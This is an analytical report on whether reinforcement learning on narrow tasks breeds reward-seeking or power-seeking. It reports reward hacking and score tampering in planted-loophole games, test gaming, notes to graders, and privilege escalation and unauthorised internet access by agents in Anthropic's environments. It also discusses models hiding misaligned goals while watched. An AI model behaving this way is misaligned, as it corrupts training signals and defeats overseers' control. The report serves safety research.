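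Math and puzzle environments are safer than coding environments because their checkers usually just read text. A faulty checker might accept a wrong answer, but the model gains only an undeserved reward. One exception is a checker for the game of 24, which has to calculate the value of an expression such as (7 − 8/8) × 4. A careless developer might do this by running the model's text as code. The puzzle would then accidentally become a coding environment, and the answer could do anything the checking program has permission to do.

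Mistakes in building an environment can also change how a model is rewarded without giving it any new actions. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. According to Anthropic, these episodes came from computer-use tasks, office work and a small set of science, technology, engineering and math environments. Anthropic tries to keep reasoning out of the reward because rewarding it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Even a simple question-and-answer environment can therefore differ from its design in ways that matter for safety.

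### Four games with planted loopholes

Experimenters can plant a flaw in an environment and see whether a model finds it during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four "vulnerability games" in which language models were trained by reinforcement learning without being told to exploit the flaws.

- **Context-conditional compliance.** Models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.
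- **Proxy metrics.** An automatic measure stood in for the quality of the work, and models learned to copy text to raise it.
- **Self-evaluation.** The models' assessments of their own answers affected the outcome, and they learned to overstate how often they were correct.
- **Reward tampering.** The environment exposed a field that contained the score, and models learned to manipulate it.

In the experiments, models often learned these shortcuts. Standard performance measures sometimes stayed the same or improved as a shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only those measures could have missed the problem.

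Some of what the models learned carried over to other tasks, in what the paper calls "structured but limited ways". Other models also learned the shortcuts when trained to imitate a capable model that had learned them. In several cases, the shortcuts persisted more strongly in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than through imitation.

*Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports on five games and makes stronger claims. It describes models as "consistently" learning to exploit the flaws, and their strategies as "generalizable skills". The later, more cautious wording is probably more reliable. It supports the view that models find loopholes in training, but gives less reason to think that a model that learns one loophole will exploit every other kind.

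None of the four shortcuts obviously gives a model power. Manipulating the score field comes closest, because the model changes part of its surroundings as well as its answer. But a higher score is useful only for getting the reward. If the field also controlled how much computing time the model got in later episodes, changing it would fully count as an opportunity to gain power.

The model also has to be able to find the loophole. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, trained Qwen 3 models, chiefly the versions with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on coding tasks with known exploits. The team tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless they were explicitly prompted to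 look for exploits. Llama models were significantly worse at finding exploits, even when prompted to look. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might find the same exploits without help.

### Flawed environments at Anthropic

Flaws also get into commercial training runs by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier saved copy. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote the notes on other tasks. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments before continuing to keep the model from learning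 the same habits again.

The notes complicate the table's column on influence. When a task has only an automatic checker, the model has nobody to influence, but it may still act as though somebody were there if it learned to do so elsewhere in the same training run. A developer who examined each math or coding environment separately would find nothing to explain the notes in those that never mentioned a reviewer.

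By that spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. The freeze was not a pause in training Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already released to a small group of customers in early April.

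During the freeze, Anthropic "flagged over 10% of environments in our production mix" and reinstated them only after fixing them. The figure covers problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share that a model could cheat in may be considerably lower. It also covers all kinds of tasks, so it is not an error rate for math problems. But some flawed environments went undetected, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

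If no honest solution can pass a task's tests, the task can encourage cheating even without an obvious loophole, because only a dishonest solution can earn the reward. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models on cybersecurity tasks to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.

Anthropic also monitors individual episodes during training, and tested a key part of this system on realistic reward hacks. According to Anthropic, the system detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. It did not reliably catch some hacks in which a model completed only the graded part of a task, or one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that another model accepted it. These misses are understandable because both kinds of hack can look much like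 ordinary work.

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments testers had assigned them. Both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then paused its higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks. A search of its recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through a sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but did find misconfigurations that models had used. Anthropic has since resumed most of the training. In a later assessment of the incidents, it warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

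Anthropic's audit found no worrying incentive to seek power, although its quality review that same spring flagged more than a tenth of its environments. These findings are compatible because a model can cheat on a test without gaining anything that would help it do something else.

### Reward hacking and instrumental action

Suppose a model can't fix a bug in a date-parsing library, so it changes a failing test so that the test passes. This is reward hacking, and the edit is a means to a reward, but it isn't the kind of instrumental action this report is about. The edit gives the model no new access, the developer deletes the sandbox when the episode ends, and an agent with some other goal would have had no reason to change the test.

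A model can also gain access without hacking the reward. For example, it might find a password that the task doesn't require and save it on another machine, which would give it more options later without raising its score.

Some reward hacks involve gaining access. If the test file is protected, the model might first look for a way to get administrator rights. These would let it open and change many other files for the rest of the episode, so getting them is an instrumental action, and editing the test afterwards is the reward hack. The reward for passing gives the model an incentive to do both. Protecting the tests makes cheating harder, but if the protection is weak, the successful attempts can be the ones that involve gaining access.

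While monitoring Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic found concerning behaviour that it compares with problems in later use, such as the model escalating its access within the execution environment when something blocked it. Anthropic saw no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at solving the task. After early internal use, it added environments designed to tempt the model to exceed its privileges and to penalise it for doing so. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, so the model couldn't score better by exceeding its privileges covertly.

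At least some of Anthropic's environments therefore contained real opportunities, and the model probably took some of them. This weakens the claim that training on checkable tasks gives a model nothing to gain, although the evidence almost certainly comes from tasks where the model could run commands rather than math questions. The model's motive is harder to establish because more access also helped with the task in these episodes. A model could have taken the same actions because it wanted to finish its work, because it wanted access for its own sake, or because it was a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode.

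## How training acts on behaviour it rarely sees

The second premise of the argument about narrow environments is that training acts only on behaviour that appears and affects reward. Biologists can make this kind of claim exact with an equation George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average value of a trait in a population changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models, treating a model's possible outputs as the population and a training step as a generation.

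### The Price equation for a language model

A trait can be any property of an output that we can score, such as flattering the user or mentioning the grader. For a prompt x and an output a, the score s(x, a) might be 1 if the output shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The *trait level* T is the average score over all prompts and outputs, weighted by their probabilities. With scores of 0 and 1, T is the share of outputs that show the trait.

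A training step makes some outputs more probable and others less. The weight ω(x, a) is an output's probability after the step divided by its probability before it, so ω = 2 means that the output has become twice as likely. The change in trait level is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

where E is an average over the outputs of the model before the step. The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s]. It measures *selection*, and it is positive when outputs with the trait gained more probability, on average, than outputs without it. The second term measures *transmission*. In it, Δs is the change in the score of one and the same output when the new version of the model replaces the old one.

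Weighting the old outputs by ω gives them their new probabilities, so the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old level, E[s], leaves E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1 and E[ωs] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s. This derivation assumes only that no output goes from impossible to possible.

The transmission term is zero whenever the score depends only on the text, because a flattering answer, for example, is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents something even when the text stays the same.

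The equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, and it can't forecast a training run unless ω is known in advance.

### One update in four cases

A simple update rule multiplies each output's probability by ω, the output's reward divided by the average reward. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a trait appears in 1% of outputs. Outputs with the trait are correct 60% of the time, and outputs without it 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.501. Correct outputs with the trait contribute 0.006 of this, so after the update the trait appears in 0.006 / 0.501, or about 1.2%, of outputs. The covariance is the increase from 1%, about 0.2 percentage points.

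| Success rate with the trait | Success rate without it | Trait level before | Trait level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 50% | 1% | 0.8% |
| No outputs show the trait | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the first case, each update multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.2. If the two success rates stayed the same on new prompts, about 25 updates would raise the trait from 1% to half of all outputs. Real training steps change the odds much less, but there are thousands of them.

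Now let the trait be an attempt to gain access that the task doesn't require. No answer to the divisor question contains such an attempt, so math training falls in the last row of the table and can't directly build or remove a tendency to make one. Suppose that a model, before any reinforcement learning, would take an unneeded administrator password in 5% of the sandboxes where one is available. Math problems contain no passwords, so even training on five million math answers wouldn't directly change that 5%. The equation therefore doesn't support the hope that long training on harmless tasks will gradually remove bad tendencies.

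A coding sandbox with an open but useless network connection is closer to the second or third row, depending on whether trying the connection uses up steps the model needed to fix the bug.

Training also shifts probability only among the possible answers to each prompt, because the developer chooses how often each prompt appears. If every answer to a prompt shows a trait, there is no answer without the trait to reinforce, so training on that prompt selects neither for nor against it. A model that ended every math solution with a complaint about its working conditions would therefore keep doing so, unless the complaints used up its length limit or training elsewhere changed the habit.

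### Rare behaviour and luck

The table uses exact probabilities, but real training works from samples. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety group Geodesic, examines the difference using a policy with three possible actions and an update close to the one JetBrains uses. In this model, an action's average push is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger push, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

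This changes the second row of the table. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, 49.5% are correct without the trait, and 0.5% are correct with it. With a learning rate of 1, a single update of this kind lowers the trait's share of the correct answers from 1% to about 0.78%, even though the trait doesn't reduce the reward. A neutral trait that starts out common would gain in the same way. However, the calculation treats all the correct answers without the trait as a single action, while a language model spreads its probability over a vast number of texts. Geodesic says its models illustrate possible effects and don't prove that language models show them.

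Chance also affects which behaviour training favours. Geodesic started several runs with two equally good actions at equal probability. Some runs ended with mostly one action and others with mostly the other, depending on which the policy happened to sample first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation between runs.

In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest approach gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a reward hack gets 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first. Its reward then plateaus, and with enough further training it switches to the hack. Seeing no hacking in the first thousand steps is therefore weak evidence about the next ten thousand if a higher-reward behaviour is rare rather than absent.

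As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates. But the steps of a behaviour can be common even when the full behaviour never occurs. Suppose that finding and using a password takes four steps: listing hidden files, opening a configuration file, copying a credential and logging in with it. If a model takes each step with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it completes the sequence on average once in 10,000 attempts. If each step is useful in ordinary debugging, training might raise its probability to 50%. The model would then complete the sequence on average once in 16 attempts, even if no rewarded episode contained all four steps.

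Researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning builds new strategies out of old parts or only amplifies skills a model already has. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this in an artificial system of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, where they knew exactly what the model had encountered before reinforcement learning. They concluded that it builds new strategies. The assumption that "zero stays at zero" is therefore safest for math questions, where even the parts of an access attempt are missing, and less safe for code.

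### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

The main objection to the second premise is that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it is more common in the outputs that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*. They compare it to an experiment begun in 1959 by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

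The first test by Soubki and colleagues used a policy small enough to write out as a table, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. They then gave some actions a trait, which they made more or less common among the high-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it was associated with high quality and less common when it was associated with low quality, although the reward rule never changed. The Price equation reproduced these changes almost exactly, as it should when every term can be calculated.

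The second test used a real but very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing from four options, and each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of them. Soubki and colleagues varied how often the suggestion was correct during training, from 10% to 90%, and rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

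They then presented 512 fixed questions with wrong suggestions and measured how much changing the suggestion changed the answer. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. For models trained with suggestions that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, the effect stayed near zero. The final estimates from the Price equation were within 0.033 of the measured changes.

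A natural explanation for the cut-off is that copying a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing at random among four options, while copying one that is right half the time may well beat a tiny model's own arithmetic. The result is less striking than the foxes' ears, because copying suggestions did raise the reward during training, even though suggestions were not part of the reward rule. It is still useful, because the model learned to defer to whoever had spoken last, while a developer who looked only at the rule would see a reward for correct arithmetic.

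The third test followed activity inside a model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems for 20 steps and tracked 15 of its internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, while accuracy kept improving after that. The equation's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the step-by-step changes.

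In this last experiment, Soubki and colleagues kept the transmission term at zero by training only the layers after the one they measured. The same text therefore always produced the same feature activity, before and after training. Training changed the text that the model wrote, and the experiment doesn't show it altering a hidden disposition behind unchanged text. The features also had no labels, so nobody knows whether any of them were related to motives.

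For narrow environments, whether the objection applies depends on the trait. Training can't reinforce attempts to gain access alongside correct math answers if the answers never contain such attempts. But math answers do contain other traits that might make these attempts more likely elsewhere, such as planning many steps ahead, trying another route when the first is blocked, or thinking about what the checker will accept. If these habits are more common in correct answers, training will strengthen them.

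The premise has another gap because different tasks share the same weights. The Price equation applies to any set of prompts, including prompts that training never uses, and on those prompts ω depends on weights that training on other tasks has changed. The model that would grab an unneeded password in 5% of suitable sandboxes would do so in 7% if math training happened to make those episodes 1.4 times as probable, even though no password appeared in training. The share could just as easily fall. The math rewards don't determine the direction, so finding it requires experiments on transfer. The premise is sound for the direct effect of reward on the behaviour it evaluates, but it doesn't guarantee that a disposition stays unchanged.

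### Selection among motives

The same analysis can be extended, more speculatively, to the reasons behind a model's outputs. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns* that influence its actions. One kind of pattern is a motivation, or "X-seeker", which pushes the model towards actions expected to lead to X. X can be as modest as having every opening bracket in a program closed. They use the idea to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains separate parts corresponding to motivations.

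They predict that training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected. Among patterns that do equally well, they expect selection to depend on how likely each was to begin with, which they call an implicit prior.

Three different motives would each lead the model to answer 24 on the divisor question: helping the user, getting a high reward, and getting the model widely deployed so that it can gain influence later. Selection can't separate them, so the prior determines which one prevails. This route to power-seeking differs from the one in the table above because the environment offers no opportunity to seek power. A motive that would lead the model to take such opportunities elsewhere still earns as much reward as any other motive that produces correct answers.

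Geodesic simulated a case like this with three patterns. One usually failed the task, one succeeded both in training and elsewhere, and one succeeded in training but behaved badly elsewhere. Runs that began with different shares of the two successful patterns had identical learning curves on the training task, but only the run that started with more of the well-behaved pattern behaved well elsewhere. This result follows from how Geodesic set up the simulation, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often real models are in this position.

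One commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's post notes that the behavioral selection model doesn't cover reflection, and expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of very capable systems. Another asks what happens if models keep learning after deployment, since selection would then continue outside the developer's environments and might favour different patterns at different times.

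It is also hard in practice to know which motive a reward has strengthened. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of inoculation prompting, which is meant to make any cheating come from obeying the prompt. Puria warns that it might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to environments with such prompts. Both outcomes would look the same in training, and Puria's broader view is that developers can't use current science to predict which one they will get.

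### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Some motives that produce correct answers are far more general than others. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when the general ones should prevail. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, where the trained model reasons about the grading process and acts on that reasoning, or reliant on a local heuristic, a habit that suits one environment. For divisor questions, a local heuristic would be to factor the number first. The post notes that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in practice without anyone intending it, but that a model could in principle earn full marks from a look-up table of good actions without representing reward.

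The outcome depends on a few quantities:

- The *skill gap* is how much more reward the model earns when it reasons about reward than when it uses the local heuristic.
- *Learnability* is how quickly each approach improves with practice. An approach gets more practice the more often the model uses it.
- *Transfer* is how much a change in one environment carries over to others. Both the tendency to think about reward and the skill of doing so can transfer.
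- *Critical diversity* is the number of different environments beyond which reward-seeking comes to dominate.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local heuristic if it starts out more skilled and the heuristic doesn't improve too fast. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster. With many environments, practice at reward-seeking in one also helps in the others. A local heuristic such as factoring the number first is useless in a zebra puzzle, so it gains less from the added variety.

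In the model, a lower starting probability of reward-seeking raises the critical diversity. The relation is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, going from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would require nine times as many environments. A low starting probability would then delay reward-seeking without ruling it out. Simulations that let the environments differ in skill, learnability and similarity produced broadly similar results.

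The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that reward-seeking earns more reward on average than the local heuristics and that it transfers at least as well as they do. The first assumption is doubtful for a math problem with a sound checker, because only the correct answer earns reward and thinking about the checker doesn't help to find it. It is more plausible for coding tasks with weak tests or unclear instructions, where guessing what the tests measure can earn more reward than reading the request carefully.

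The post itself lists several other assumptions as unrealistic: that every attempt falls into one of two classes, that effects from different environments simply add together, and that getting better at the task through local heuristics does not improve reward-seeking attempts. Relaxing the last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since a model that reasons about the grader can also use everything it has learned about factoring. The toy model also ignores length penalties, which would discourage spending tokens on reasoning about the grader.

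One commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking generalises well, training might favour it, however rare it was at first, because one general skill is easier to learn than a thousand local ones. But if reward-seeking works only on top of the local skills, the network's capacity would be better used for those. The same commenter pointed out that generality can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

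Another commenter asked which two things the post was distinguishing. The post's author replied that it was separating taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimising for it, and that a reward-seeker might behave very badly or perfectly well outside training. The commenter objected that this confuses whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something it can influence. A system that plans ahead but treats the grading as fixed could still do terrible things to score well by the stated measure. On either view, more reward-seeking would not necessarily mean more harm.

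The post proposes testing the model with small experiments, because it describes analysing existing training runs as hopelessly difficult. A researcher would first fine-tune a language model to reason about reward some of the time, and choose environments where this reasoning helps. They would then train on each environment separately to measure the skill gap and the transfer, and finally train on larger and larger sets of environments to see whether a smaller initial push is enough.

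Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, moves from toy models towards measurement. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and they want to give researchers a shared basis for testing them.

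The argument about variety in *Physics of RL* is one of these. If computation is fixed at a million attempts, split evenly across ten environments, each local heuristic gets at most 100,000 attempts of practice. With a thousand environments, it gets at most 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere and transfers perfectly can draw on all million attempts in both cases. The argument holds only if such a strategy exists and earns reward.

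*Physics of RL* suggests in a footnote that the same analysis could apply to power-seeking, if power-seeking brings a benefit in a large enough part of training. Narrow environments provide no such benefit, and adding more kinds of puzzle does not increase the pressure on a model to acquire things if none of the puzzles contains anything to acquire. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that generalists trained across many environments would still face strong pressure to accumulate resources and preserve themselves. That is plausible only if some of those environments contain resources worth having or a shutdown worth avoiding. Reward-seeking is different because every environment has a reward, so training on many kinds of narrow task could in principle strengthen it without offering any opportunity to gain power.

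### Distant rewards

The length of time a model must act before it receives a reward also affects what selection can favour. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* compares two extremes. A system that learns a game with thousands of moves before any reward must learn a policy made up almost entirely of intermediate steps. A text predictor is graded immediately after each prediction, so it has no apparent incentive to develop external instrumental abilities that span more than one prediction.

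*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* makes the same point about the target of training. When the target is one tiny region in a huge space of outcomes, a system can reach it by many routes, including through money or access, but a target that specifies the right output for every input leaves no room for pursuing anything else along the way. A commenter on that post objected to calling a predictor's target a reward function, because rewards in reinforcement learning normally depend on states of the world, while a predictor's score depends on its text. The objection is partly about words, but the difference matters here because changing the world can't improve a score that depends only on the text.

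Math training falls between the two extremes. The model takes a single action and is graded immediately, but it may write 30,000 tokens for that one reward, and the checker constrains only the last few. The reasoning before the answer can contain anything that leads to the correct answer, including thoughts about the checker. The model can therefore think instrumentally, but there is still no file or password for it to act on.

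Both are present in a bug-fixing task. Suppose a model runs 50 commands before the tests run, and three of them obtain administrator rights it didn't need. If the tests pass, GRPO gives those three commands the same advantage as the other 47. They will be neutral on average if such detours are equally common in successful and failed attempts. But extra rights sometimes remove an obstacle, and if that makes the detours even slightly more common in successful attempts, selection can favour them, as in the first row of the table.

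In the discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter argues that rewarding outcomes favours reasoning that is good at achieving outcomes. Another replies that developers choose this, because a reward could also depend on how the model achieves the outcome. The discussion also includes a suggestion to score a model's whole reasoning for how well it fits a set of written principles, but a model scored this way may learn to hide what it is thinking. A developer could instead score only the commands a model runs, but would then need a judge that can tell when the model needed administrator rights.

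## What a training record without instrumental behaviour shows

Suppose a developer searches the transcripts of a long, completed training run and finds no case of the model taking access it didn't need. How much the developer learns about the model's disposition depends on how likely a model with a different disposition would have been to produce the same record.

### Twenty refusals

Take two hypotheses. Under hypothesis D, the model has a disposition to gain access and takes 20% of the opportunities it notices. Under hypothesis N, it has no such disposition and takes only 1%, perhaps because it sometimes misreads a task. Bayes' rule gives the update:

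odds on D after the record = odds on D before × P(clean record | D) / P(clean record | N)

If the run consisted of divisor questions and zebra puzzles, the model had nothing it could take. Both hypotheses then give a record without instrumental behaviour a probability of 1, so the record doesn't change the odds between them, whether the run had 50 answers or five million.

Suppose the model noticed 20 opportunities in coding sandboxes and took none. If it treats each one independently, the probability of taking none is 0.8^20, or about 0.012, under D and 0.99^20, or about 0.82, under N. Someone who started with even odds should then give D about 1.4%, and someone who started 90% sure of D should give it about 11%. Each opportunity the model passes up cuts the odds on D by about a fifth. A single opportunity taken would multiply them by 20, enough to cancel about 14 passed up.

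These figures depend heavily on how one counts. If the sandboxes contained 20 opportunities but the model noticed only five, D falls to about 26%, not 1.4%. If the 20 episodes were copies of one sandbox and the model does the same thing in each, they count as a single refusal and D is still 45%. It's hard to know what a model noticed. A researcher can search its written reasoning for mentions of a password, but the model may see a password in a file and not mention it.

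The usefulness of access doesn't justify a take rate of 20%. Zack M. Davis remarked that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* disagrees, arguing that anyone who predicts bad outcomes must take a stance on how an AI tends to select plans. Without at least a rough take rate, we can't say how probable a clean record is under D, so nothing in the transcripts could count for or against D.

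### A model that holds back

A third hypothesis, H, is that the model wants access but does not take it while it expects to be caught. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* argues that highly capable future systems with misaligned goals would behave this way, following human preferences only while they predicted that supervisors would penalise them for doing otherwise, which is usually the case in training. Their good behaviour would earn high reward and so reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. Once they detected that training was over, they would seek power more directly, possibly with strategies they had never used.

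Under H, 20 refusals in a closely watched sandbox have a probability of about 1. Suppose someone starts with 49.5% on D, 49.5% on N and 1% on H. After the 20 refusals, D is at 1.4%, N at 96% and H at 2.4%. H more than doubles mainly because D loses nearly all of its share. H also gains slightly on N, but only because N allows the occasional slip. If N described a harmless model that never slips, a spotless record would be as likely under N as under H, and no amount of supervised good behaviour could distinguish the two.

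The objection that this reasoning makes a worry immune to evidence is partly fair. A hypothesis gains no support from passing a test it could not fail, so anyone who thinks H likely needs reasons other than the clean record. H also requires more of a model than D does, because the model must have a hidden aim, recognise when someone is watching, and keep up the pretence over a very large number of episodes.

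Clumsy versions of H can be tested. Suppose that in 10% of cases the model wrongly believes it is unwatched, and that it takes 20% of the opportunities in those cases, for an overall rate of 2%. Twenty refusals would hardly distinguish this model from N, but 200 would cut its odds relative to N to about an eighth. Older and weaker models are useful to test because they should be worse at pretending. Researchers could also set up episodes where the model has good reason to think nobody is watching.

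A model can produce the same record without any hidden aim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the company's alignment benchmarks. If training penalises a model for taking passwords in a few dozen test scenarios, the model may learn to leave passwords alone only in places that look like those scenarios. It would then pass every similar test, but the results would not show how it would behave in a customer's network.

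### What a search can miss

A clean record shows only that nobody found a violation. If a model takes a share p of the opportunities it notices, and a search catches a share d of those it takes, the probability of a clean record over n noticed opportunities is (1 − pd)^n. The table applies this formula to the 20 opportunities above, starting from even odds between D and N.

| Share of violations the search catches | P(clean record) under D | P(clean record) under N | Probability of D afterwards |
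|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.012 | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.019 | 0.83 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.98 | 41% |

Missing a tenth of violations barely weakens a search, but missing nine tenths makes it nearly worthless. Treating misses as random, as the formula does, is optimistic because a search may miss a whole category of violations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a miss of this sort. After learning that its Claude models might have had internet access during some cybersecurity tests, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked one set. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained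 a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first scan could not have found because it didn't include those transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

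Finding all four incidents again is only a modest check on the method. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that caught 80% would do so about 41% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble any other incidents in the files. A filter for internet access would also miss a model that found an administrator's password and used it inside a sealed sandbox. The search is therefore good evidence that serious unauthorised use of the internet was rare, but much weaker evidence about instrumental action in general.

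### When absence counts

A math training record with no instrumental behaviour can rule out some theories. Suppose someone believes that trained models have an unconditional drive for resources, strong enough that one in every 100,000 answers contains a futile attempt to get them, such as a command to rent a server in the middle of a solution. A run the size of R1-Zero's would contain about 53 of these attempts. If a competent search found none, the theory would be untenable in that form. It doesn't matter that the commands could never have worked, because the theory predicts only attempts.

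*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) describes a tendency somewhere between this blind drive and a calculated plan. Taylor argues that models could come to want power regardless of its usefulness, and that they might be excellent at a checkable skill such as hacking but poor at judging whether a particular hack serves a larger plan. Such a model could take dangerous actions as part of a scheme with no plausible chance of success. Twenty refusals are stronger evidence against this tendency than against patient scheming, because a model that misjudges its chances has less reason to wait for good ones.

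The absence of instrumental behaviour is also informative when the model had many opportunities for it that took little effort. A record from a coding sandbox where the model had spare steps and an open network connection it didn't need is much stronger evidence than a record of any number of divisor questions. If using the connection takes steps the model needs for its task, even a model with the disposition may leave it alone. Training may also have removed the habit in that environment by the end of the run, so transcripts from the first few hundred training steps can contain evidence about the original disposition that later ones lack.

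No coding sandbox offers the near-absolute power that Tarsney treats as the exceptional case. If a model turns down an extra hour of computing time, that is fairly indirect evidence about the cases where the theory's predictions are firmest.

### Finding the behaviour is ambiguous too

Suppose researchers train a model by reinforcement learning only on math, then put it in a sandbox, where it takes a password it doesn't need. This behaviour may have come from earlier training rather than from the math, because the model had already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people want money and fictional machines resist being switched off. Taylor names personas, the characters a model can adopt, as a source of power-seeking tendencies alongside reinforcement learning. The wording of the prompt could also have suggested the action.

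A model that already tended to take passwords would be just as likely to take one as a model that learned to do so from the math rewards. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run the same test on the model from before reinforcement learning. If both versions take about 5% of the passwords they notice, the rewards don't explain the tendency. Detecting a small difference requires a large sample. If the true rates were 5% and 7%, each version would need to notice about 1,100 passwords for the gap to reach two standard errors.

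Even a clear difference between the models could reflect skill rather than motive. The earlier model may have taken no passwords because it couldn't operate the sandbox well enough to come across one. In that case, reinforcement learning would have taught the skill, and any motive would have come from somewhere else. Comparing the share of encountered passwords that each model takes, rather than the total number, partly corrects for this.

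### Goals that fit the training record

Some safety researchers object that instrumental convergence is a theory about what an agent does after training, in pursuit of whatever goals training gave it, and not about its behaviour during training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) turns this idea into a theorem.

They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward for each state it could be in. This goal need not match the reward the developer used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training.

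In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the record could not show whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The training record does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping rewards among those states gives a goal that still fits the record. Krakovna and Kramar place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can reach only states it never saw in training. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. Other states may be *recurrent*, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit.

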